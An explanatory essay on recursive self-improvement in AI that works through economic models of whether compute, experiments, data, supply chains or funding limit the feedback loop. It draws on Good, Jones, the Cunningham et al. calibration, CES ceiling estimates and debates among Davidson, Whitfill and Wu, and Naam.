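# Which constraint binds first in recursive self-improvement: data, compute, supply chain or economics

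## What recursive self-improvement needs, and when a shortage binds

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which in turn contribute more. The statistician Irving John Good sketched the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) and gave it its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The 1965 paper describes a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

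Intelligence is the only input in Good's argument. Anyone who designs an AI system in 2026, human or machine, also needs chips to test the design on, electricity to run them, data to train on and somebody willing to pay. Making the designer cleverer does not, at least immediately, increase the supply of any of these.

Writers disagree about how strong the feedback must be to count as recursive self-improvement. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, found that some apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models. Others keep it for feedback that produces faster-than-exponential growth, or for systems that improve with no human help. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the last sense and defines the term as an AI system designing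 and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The broad sense is more useful for thinking about shortages, because a shortage can slow a loop that still has people in it, and such a loop already exists. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the loop as a research arrangement spread over AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, so it does not need a program that rewrites its own code.

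### One turn of the loop

Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* describes how Andrej Karpathy, then an independent researcher, ran a small part of the loop in March 2026. He had built Nanochat, a chatbot about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, and after months of work he could train it in just over two hours on a single computer. He then asked an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task by itself, to shorten that time. Two days later training took one hour and 48 minutes, and five days after that it took one hour and 39 minutes. Among other changes, the agent had chosen better starting values and widened the stretch of text that the model attends to. Karpathy said none of the changes was very novel, but he had missed them.

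At a large laboratory, a turn of the loop needs the same inputs but costs far more. Someone suspects that a change to the model's structure, data or training procedure will produce a better model, and then someone writes the code to try it. Both steps take labour. Until recently that meant salaries, but AI systems now do much of the coding (more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 came from Claude). Their labour uses inference compute, the computing power that a laboratory spends on running finished models, including models that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote that figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and add that they found no data on what any laboratory spends on inference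 for research.

The next step is a trial run, which trains a model, usually a small one, to find out whether the idea works. Trial runs use experimental compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and the rest on the final training runs of its products.

Ideas that survive go into a full training run, which produces a released model. The computing power this run uses is called training compute. Better ideas reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that amount. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The full run also needs data, which includes text, images and, increasingly, reinforcement-learning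 environments. These are simulated tasks with an automatic score, in which a model learns by trial and error.

The run produces a better model, which is then used for research, and the next turn begins. Research doesn't speed up immediately, because staff have to check the new model's work and find secure machines for it to work on. Both jobs grow with the volume of work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of the loop, includes a delay between a gain in capability and the resulting faster research, and allows some of the gain to be lost along the way.

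Money pays for the staff, the chips and the data. The better model earns some of it back from customers, and its promise attracts investors. But Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think-tank at Georgetown University, says in the Hindustan Times article that data-centre capacity has to be shared among paying users, the training of future models and open-ended research, so heavy demand from users can slow research in the short term. In the longer term, those users help to pay for more capacity.

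### Assistance, automation and acceleration

AI already helps people develop AI, but full automation of AI research is still a forecast. Self-sustaining acceleration is a further forecast, and neither AI assistance nor full automation would guarantee it.

AI can help researchers a great deal while most of the research process still runs at human speed. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, warns against reading the figure as eight times the research. He still estimates from his models that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good as the old.

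Cunningham and colleagues set a higher bar for automation, calling research automatable when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The cost condition matters because a system that could replace a researcher at fifty times the salary would change little. Even a laboratory that could automate its research might keep its human researchers because of regulation or habit.

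Self-sustaining acceleration means progress that keeps getting faster through AI's own contribution, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. AI assistance does not guarantee it, because improvements can get harder to find faster than AI speeds up research. Suppose a laboratory takes a year to double its algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling produces a model that makes research 1.5 times as fast as before. Suppose also that the easy ideas have gone, so each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. The second doubling then takes 16 months and the third about 21, so progress slows even though AI helps more at every step. If each new model instead tripled the speed of research, the second doubling would take eight months and the third a little over five.

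Although the numbers are invented, the opposing effects they illustrate are real. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady technical progress has required ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues, who express the balance between these effects as a formal condition, cite this pattern against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine. Such a machine could design a better one, but whether an explosion follows depends on how much harder the next improvement is and whether some other input runs short. Even a laboratory staffed entirely by machines can still run out of easy ideas or chips.

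AI research could also accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. METR (2026) faulted Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility. A CSET report quoted in the Hindustan Times article goes further, describing a scenario in which AI's growing share of the work multiplies research productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold and more, and the faster pace soon overcomes whatever was hard to automate at first. It is plausible that faster research would overcome a lack of know-how, but much less plausible that it would overcome a lack of physical infrastructure.

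Speed matters for catastrophic risk because safeguards take time to test. A laboratory can complete a three-month safety evaluation between models that arrive a year apart, but if they arrive two months apart, it has to delay the next model, and its competitors may not wait. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the danger as cumulative, with each turn of the loop leaving less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps to build the next one. A shortage of chips or power therefore allows more time for testing by slowing the loop, though it is not a deliberate or reliable safeguard.

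### What it means for a constraint to bind

An input is the binding constraint at a given moment if more of it would speed progress the most, while the other inputs have slack. Suppose a laboratory's staff can design 60 experiments a week and its chips can run 100. The laboratory completes 60, so staff are the binding constraint. Hiring would raise that number because idle chips could run the extra experiments, whereas any added chips would also sit idle.

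Now suppose AI raises design capacity tenfold, to 600 a week. Output rises only from 60 to 100, a factor of 1.67, because chips are now the binding constraint. The other 500 designs pile up each week. Doubling the chips would double output, but another tenfold increase in design capacity would not raise it. The laboratory can therefore truthfully report both that AI has made its designers ten times as productive and that its research has sped up by two-thirds.

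Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts limit the overall speed. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more code, and staff came up with more ideas and projects than the company had the capacity to pursue.

Unlike the example, real research allows some trade between the two inputs. A laboratory with 600 designs to test can run the most promising 100, or redesign its trials so that each needs less computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, agrees that each input is only as useful as the other allows, but uses a less strict formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under that formula, ten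 times the labour on the same chips yields about 3.5 times the progress. That is twice what the example gives, but only about a third of the increase in labour. One of the main disagreements between people who expect a bottleneck and people who do not is how far AI researchers can substitute for chips.

### Ending the trend, or failing to speed it up

Much of the argument about bottlenecks confuses what will end the present growth trend with what stops AI research labour from speeding that trend up.

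The present trend in AI progress depends on rapidly growing inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that growth stops, because the grid can't supply more power or investors stop funding it, progress loses one of its main sources, whether or not AI does any of the research.

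A speed-up can fail while the trend is in perfect health. Go back to the laboratory with 600 designs and chips for 100, and let its chips grow 3.3-fold a year with each experiment staying the same size. Its output now grows 3.3-fold a year too, which looks like a boom. Yet chips set that pace, and better AI designers cannot raise it. After about a year and a half the chips catch up with the 600 designs, and design capacity binds again unless it has grown in the meantime. (If experiments get bigger as models do, the chips take longer to catch up.)

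Conversely, chip supply might stall altogether while AI researchers go on finding better algorithms for the chips that exist. If each gain helped produce further gains, the result would be what forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Proof that the electricity grid cannot carry ten more years of growth would therefore show when the trend might end, but it would not rule out AI labour accelerating progress before then, or even afterwards.

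### Constraints inside constraints

Data, compute, supply chain and money depend on one another. Money can buy chips only as fast as factories make them, and chips are useful only in a data centre with enough power to run them. Suppose a laboratory raises enough money for chips that could run 600 experiments a week, but its supplier can deliver only enough this year for 300, and its data centre has electricity for only 150. The laboratory will run 150, and neither more funding nor more chips would raise that number. If the power company then doubled the connection, the laboratory could run 300, at which point chip supply would also bind.

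These layers differ in lead time, the delay between ordering new capacity and being able to use it. A company can raise money in weeks, but a chip factory or power station takes years to build. AI may shorten some of the engineering, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that work requiring physical manipulation, such as making better AI chips, "cannot be sped up arbitrarily" and will slow the self-improvement loop. Anthropic expects progress to continue but concedes that the binding constraint could be chip fabrication, grid expansion or the bandwidth of the links between chips.

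Because the constraints are nested, which one binds first also depends on whether we consider one laboratory or the whole industry. A well-funded laboratory can usually get more chips by outbidding its rivals, so money seems to be its limit. But once chip factories are running at full capacity, extra spending across the industry mostly raises prices, and it adds chips only after someone builds another factory.

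## How a shortage weakens the feedback loop

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which do more of the research that produces better algorithms. In September 2026, Cunningham and eight other economists published an economic model that assigns a number to each link in this loop. Progress accelerates by itself only if the product of these numbers is greater than 1. A shortage of chips or data slows the loop by reducing one of them.

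Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1 per cent more chips let a laboratory run 0.5 per cent more experiments, the elasticity of experiments with respect to chips is 0.5.

### From research effort to better models

The core of the model is a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the pace of discovery depends on how many researchers are at work and on how much they have already discovered. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the equation as

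dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI research, A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some work. β is above zero because researchers find the easy ideas first.

Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a fixed staff doubles algorithmic efficiency in its first year. The same staff adds the same absolute amount each year after that, so efficiency grows by only 50 per cent in the second year and 33 per cent in the third. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the laboratory would have to double its staff every year.

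Cunningham and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists, for this pattern in other industries. Ideas are probably getting harder to find in AI research too, as Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded after estimating an economic model of it. Noah Smith describes their work in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Progress could still accelerate, because in Jones's equation a growing staff can make up for ideas being harder to find, and AI could provide a staff that grows whenever the algorithms improve.

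Cunningham and colleagues therefore add capability to the equation. A model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and capability in turn adds to research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for their experiments. With outside inputs held fixed, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × research response × capability response > 1

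The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows a 1 per cent rise in research effort. In Jones's notation it equals λ/β. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, express it in doublings, so the return is 1 if doubling research input doubles software efficiency and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. The research response is the percentage rise in research effort when models become 1 per cent more capable. The capability response is the percentage gain in capability when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient.

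The product has to exceed 1 for each gain in efficiency to lead to a larger one. If efficiency rises by 1 per cent and the capability response is 2, models become 2 per cent more capable. With a research response of 0.3, research effort rises by 0.6 per cent, and with a return of 1 this raises efficiency by a further 0.6 per cent. The next time around the loop, the gain is 0.36 per cent, and the effect soon dies out. If the research response were 0.6 instead, the original 1 per cent gain would lead to a further gain of 1.2 per cent, and then one of 1.44 per cent.

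### Where each shortage enters

| What runs short | What the shortage holds back | Which number falls |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The parts of research that AI agents can't do alone | Research response |
| Experimental compute | Trial runs of new ideas | Research response |
| Inference compute | The number of AI researchers at work | Research response |
| Training compute | The runs that turn better algorithms into better models | Capability response |
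| Data | What a model can learn from a run | Capability response |
| Chips, electricity or money | Every kind of compute | Research response and capability response |

The laboratory with 600 experiment designs a week and enough chips to run only 100 is an extreme case. Its research response is zero, so the whole product is zero, even if the rest of the loop works well. If the laboratory had idle chips instead, nearly all the extra design work would turn into research.

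Real laboratories are somewhere in between, and how fast the response falls depends on how far extra labour can replace scarce chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the degree of substitution from the records of four laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

A shortage of data or training compute weakens the loop at a later point. Researchers may find better algorithms just as quickly, but each discovery improves the next model less, either because the model has too little data to learn from or because the algorithm helps only in very large training runs. That model then helps less with research than it would have without the shortage.

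Cunningham and colleagues model the feedback through revenue separately and leave it out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower.

More chips let researchers search for more ideas, but none of these shortages changes the return to research. That return depends on how hard the remaining ideas are to find and how much researchers duplicate one another's work.

### Working through the calibration

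Capability has no natural unit, so Cunningham and colleagues measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single ECI score. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The research response is then the proportional rise in research effort per additional ECI point.

They estimate the capability response from the historical relation between ECI scores and training compute. Scores have risen about 4.5 points with each doubling of compute, an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale. They then assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute.

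They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works as long as efficiency grows at a steady pace. According to a 2024 estimate, efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also tripled, because staff and chips were both growing roughly threefold a year. This gives a return of 1.

Nobody has measured the research response, so they leave it as an unknown, x, and ask how large it must be. The condition becomes 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, which holds if x is above roughly 0.15, meaning each extra ECI point has to add about 15 per cent to research effort. Anthropic would have met the condition if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

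Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Anthropic staff who answered a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (ln 4 / 16).

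The product is then about 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger to sustain acceleration. Research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those same 16 points to reach the threshold.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress for as long as outside inputs keep growing. Suppose that growth in staff and chips would, without any feedback, raise algorithmic efficiency by 10 per cent a year. With a product of 0.56, the better models add a further 5.6 per cent, that gain adds another 3.1 per cent, and the total eventually approaches 23 per cent a year. Now suppose that a shortage of experimental compute halves the laboratory's research response. Even if the original 10 per cent continues, the product falls to 0.28 and the total to about 14 per cent. If the outside growth also stops, the yearly percentage gain dwindles. At today's estimated strength,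 the loop therefore makes progress more sensitive to the supply of chips and staff, because each percentage point of efficiency growth from those inputs eventually adds more than two points to the total.

### How reliable the numbers are

In a METR (2026) note, two of the nine economists describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the loop, and they say the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming. The results are sensitive to small changes in the inputs, which supports their caution.

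One estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list, from February 2026, is tenfold a year for AI software as a whole. If that replaces the threefold figure and everything else stays the same, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would lower the return again. The calibration leaves out the recent surge in inference compute for research because the spending on it is unknown.

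Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic about the return. They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months and conclude that it probably grows faster than the research effort behind it. They also consider a future in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms could then double the number of AI researchers those chips can run. In that case the research response and the capability response multiply to 1, so a return above 1 is enough for acceleration.

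The estimated return to research effort depends on what counts as effort. Eth and Davidson count only human researchers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also count experimental compute, which has grown quickly. If past discoveries needed the extra experiments, then counting only people credits researchers with progress that partly came from chips, and the estimated return is too high. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power would slow the loop, but they expect better algorithms to also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

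The estimate of the research response is even weaker. The fourfold gain comes from people judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. It also measures only help with human work, which is one part of research effort. The survey was about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap to Opus 4.8.

Averaging over 16 points could hide a recent rise in the response. If the last eight points had brought the whole fourfold gain, the response would now be about 17 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. The authors think the response is increasing. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

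They also describe a way to estimate the response without surveys. A laboratory that allocates its research budget sensibly will spend more on whatever contributes more, so the share it spends on inference indicates how much AI systems contribute to its research. The research response is this share multiplied by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 imply a factor between 0.15 and 0.3.

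Even at 0.3, inference would have to take about half of all research spending before the loop reached the threshold. If it takes a tenth, the response is only 1.5 to 3 per cent a point and the product is between 0.1 and 0.2. This is far below the figure that the survey gives. The two methods disagree by a factor of three to six, and publishing one spending figure would do a good deal to settle which is closer. (The 2023 estimates may be out of date as well.)

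According to the paper, the capability response is the best measured of the three. But the estimate assumes that better algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable, which may not hold if some algorithms help only in the largest training runs.

### Growth spurts

The loop can exceed the threshold for a while and then fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others.

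In their example, training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. The total compute is the sum of what the two processes use, so if A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, 90 for the process that AI can improve and 10 for the other. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in the larger process raises overall efficiency by 0.9 per cent, because that process uses 90 per cent of the compute.

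Suppose AI makes the larger process ten times as efficient, cutting its cost from 90 units to 9. The whole run now costs 19 units, so overall efficiency has risen more than fivefold, which would look like a dramatic acceleration. But the improved process now accounts for less than half of the total cost, so making it another 1 per cent more efficient raises overall efficiency by only 0.47 per cent. A loop that would have a strength of 1.5 if AI improved both processes has therefore weakened from 1.35 to about 0.7. However much AI improves the larger process, the run can never cost less than 10 units. Progress picks up again only if AI learns to improve the other process.

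A spurt can also end because a process is close to its natural limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when it makes a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where checking takes more.

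They describe an experiment in an appendix that fits this pattern. METR researchers had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and spending more on them kept producing results. The agents seem to have used up the easy ideas quickly, but their results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence for how agents would do in a large laboratory.

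Fast progress on algorithms might also fail to carry over into most practical work. AI could become much better at tasks with quick, reliable scores, including much of AI research, while a shortage of data holds it back on messier tasks. The feedback loop would continue, because it needs only the abilities that are useful for research. A shortage of real-world data would therefore be less of an obstacle to acceleration than to building a broadly capable model.

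The speed of a strong feedback loop depends on how long each turn takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that capability cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless that time shrinks towards zero. If every new model needs at least a month of training, a laboratory can produce at most twelve successive models a year, however much each improves on the last. Scarce training compute can therefore slow even a loop that is well above the threshold, by keeping training runs long.

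### Naam's estimate of a weaker loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, writing on Noah Smith's blog in September 2026, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that it is currently too weak, but by a factor of only 1.8.

Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does real research. He cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. OpenAI's models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time on tasks of less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. Naam contrasts this with the roughly four hours he extrapolates from GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score, though he grants that the tasks differ.

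The research response is small if scores rise but research performance does not. OpenAI's records are only indirect evidence of a small response, because they measure how often AI finishes a task alone. A model that fails one task in five can still save a researcher hours each day, and that help counts towards research effort even though a person has to step in.

Naam also expects diminishing returns at every step, including from adding more agents. In the October 2026 follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues makes more favorable assumptions. It holds the return to research and the capability response constant, and it uses the fourfold survey answer without adjusting it.

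The survey answer alone could account for much of the difference. METR also surveyed technical workers in early 2026, and they reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If these replace the fourfold figure and nothing else changes, the loop would have to be about 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. The spending method, with inference at a tenth of the research budget, gives a factor of roughly 5 to 10. Other combinations of assumptions would give a similar range, so the overlap doesn't show that Naam is right. But the factor of 1.8 depends heavily on the fourfold figure, which its own authors think is too high.

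The size of the gap affects how soon a shortage could become the main obstacle to acceleration. If the research response is already 9 per cent a point, somewhat better agents could bring the loop to the threshold, and getting past it would then depend on whether laboratories had the chips to run them. If the response is nearer 2 per cent, agents would first have to take over much more of the research that people still do, and extra chips alone would not close the gap.

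## Compute for experiments and for running AI researchers

A laboratory that handed all its research to AI would still need chips, both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. Researchers can seldom tell from theory alone whether a change to a model will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it and compare them. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought reports on its interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewees discussed a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every employee, giving a company 900 times as much research labour. Forethought concluded that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck.

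Running AI researchers also takes chips away from experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 100 racks of chips, with ten running AI researchers and 90 running experiments. Doubling the number of AI researchers leaves 80 racks for experiments. Doubling it again leaves 60, and a third doubling leaves only 20. More efficient models help because the same ten racks can run more researchers, but those researchers will also have more ideas to test.

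Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that because experiments already limit research output, a laboratory should use no compute to run AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of the best human researcher. This overlooks how much research work doesn't require original ideas. An agent that finds the bug in a failed training run saves the compute that the next failed run would have wasted.

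### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function, in which a single number fixes how easily one input replaces the other. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 10 means progress ten times as fast as now. The weight α, which Davidson sets to 0.5, is how much compute counts relative to labour. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

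If compute stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as labour grows without limit. The formula then reduces to Y = α^(1/ρ), which with equal weights is 2^(−1/ρ). When ρ is −0.2, this is 2^5, or 32. On those assumptions, no number of AI researchers could make progress more than 32 times as fast as today without more compute.

| Exponent ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
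|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | None |

Unless the exponent is close to −1, it has little effect on the gain from the first tenfold increase in labour, but it greatly affects the gains from further increases. At −0.4, adding any amount of labour beyond the first tenfold increase can speed progress up by at most another factor of 2.3.

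A ceiling on research speed also weakens the feedback loop long before research reaches that ceiling. With an exponent of −0.4, another 1 per cent of labour adds 0.5 per cent to the speed of research today, but only 0.28 per cent once labour has grown tenfold and 0.06 per cent once it has grown 900-fold. The research response falls as this gain shrinks, so a loop that starts above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration can drop below it while the AI researchers are still improving. Because ideas get harder to find, progress at a laboratory close to its ceiling will slow unless it gets more chips.

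Researchers at Epoch AI took the exponent of −0.4 from a 2014 study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. Davidson reports that estimates of the exponent from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100.

The assumption of equal weights matters as much as the exponent. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for 59 to 75 per cent of a frontier laboratory's research spending and salaries for the rest. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending indicates its weight. If compute's weight, α, is two-thirds instead of a half, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 for an exponent of −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 for −0.2.

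When the exponent is zero, compute sets no ceiling on progress, but a heavy weight on compute still slows recursive self-improvement. Greenblatt's formula, which uses powers of 0.55 and 0.45, is an example of this case. Ho and Whitfill give compute a power of two-thirds, which leaves one-third for labour. This cuts the effective return to research by two-thirds, and all their estimates then fall below 1, the threshold for a software intelligence explosion.

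### Two opposite estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figures with an estimate from AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how each laboratory responded as wages rose relative to the price of computation. When chips get cheaper, a firm that can easily replace staff with chips will buy many more chips per employee, while a firm that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix.

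A 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computation went with a rise of about 2.6 per cent in the laboratories' research compute per employee, which gives an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. With an elasticity above 1, a fixed stock of chips does not put a ceiling on research output, because abundant AI labour could make up for the lack of additional compute.

The second version of the model gave the opposite answer. Whitfill and Wu assumed that researchers need "frontier experiments", which are close in size to the largest models. The largest models grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Laboratories still shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if researchers were of little use without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative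 values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1 and the supply of experiments is fixed, a software intelligence explosion requires each discovery to make later ones easier, so much easier that a fixed human staff could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

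Whitfill and Wu's data cannot show which version is right, mainly because laboratories do not publish their research compute. The only available figure came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the first estimate, but a ratio that changed over the decade would distort both estimates.

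The problem is worse for frontier experiments. Their number depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which the authors assume is constant, so they concede that this estimate could be badly wrong. The second version accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the data, compared with 86 per cent for the first. But this close fit is weak evidence, because the second version uses training compute to explain research compute per employee, and the authors had calculated research compute from training compute.

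On the other hand, if the first version were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate, but it collapsed. The other data are also rough, since headcounts include sales and operations staff and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The analysis also assumes that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, so even a perfect estimate would describe what happened when laboratories hired more people, which may be a poor guide to adding AI researchers.

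### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Davidson thinks the ceiling is much higher than the manufacturing figures suggest. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas full automation of AI research would change it by a factor of thousands. Bottlenecks also tend to appear weaker in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

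These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they do not show what the right number is. A laboratory would also have to test its new way of working, at least partly on the same chips.

His most important argument is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment uses. Suppose a discovery halves the computing power needed both for an experiment and for running an AI researcher. The same chips can then support twice as many of each, so research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between the two. The ceiling on research effort rises with every such discovery. The loop accelerates if the return to research is above 1, as Eth and Davidson calculated for a fixed stock of chips.

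This argument works only if researchers can learn enough from small experiments that stay at the same level of capability. If a useful experiment has to use, say, 1 per cent of the computing power of the largest training run, better algorithms do not reduce the number of chips it needs. They improve the experiment and the largest run equally, so a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run only as many experiments as before.

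Davidson argues that experiments near the frontier were not the bottleneck on algorithmic progress over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments. If they had been the bottleneck, he argues, progress would have slowed, but he thinks it held steady. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a steady pace quite weak, because researchers have only an average growth rate. Laboratories also added staff and total compute throughout the decade, which could have hidden the effect of a growing shortage of large experiments.

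A team at the University of Chicago's XLab examined the question more directly by reviewing the literature on past advances and running some small tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, written by a member of the team, reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic replying to the LessWrong copy called this false, saying that researchers had first developed the three largest advances at tiny scale.

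The critic also objected to the tests. Only one of the advances the team tested, multi-query attention, counted as dependent on compute, and the test measured whether it made small models better at prediction. Multi-query attention is meant to make models cheaper to run, so a failure to improve prediction is not evidence that it needs scale.

Both sides could be partly right, since discovering an idea may take much less compute than proving it works. A researcher can invent a method on a tiny model, but the laboratory has to choose among hundreds of methods that all look promising on tiny models. The critic accepts that the versions in use today probably benefited from larger experiments. If AI multiplies the number of promising ideas, the compute needed to choose among them will matter more, unless AI is also better at predicting which will scale.

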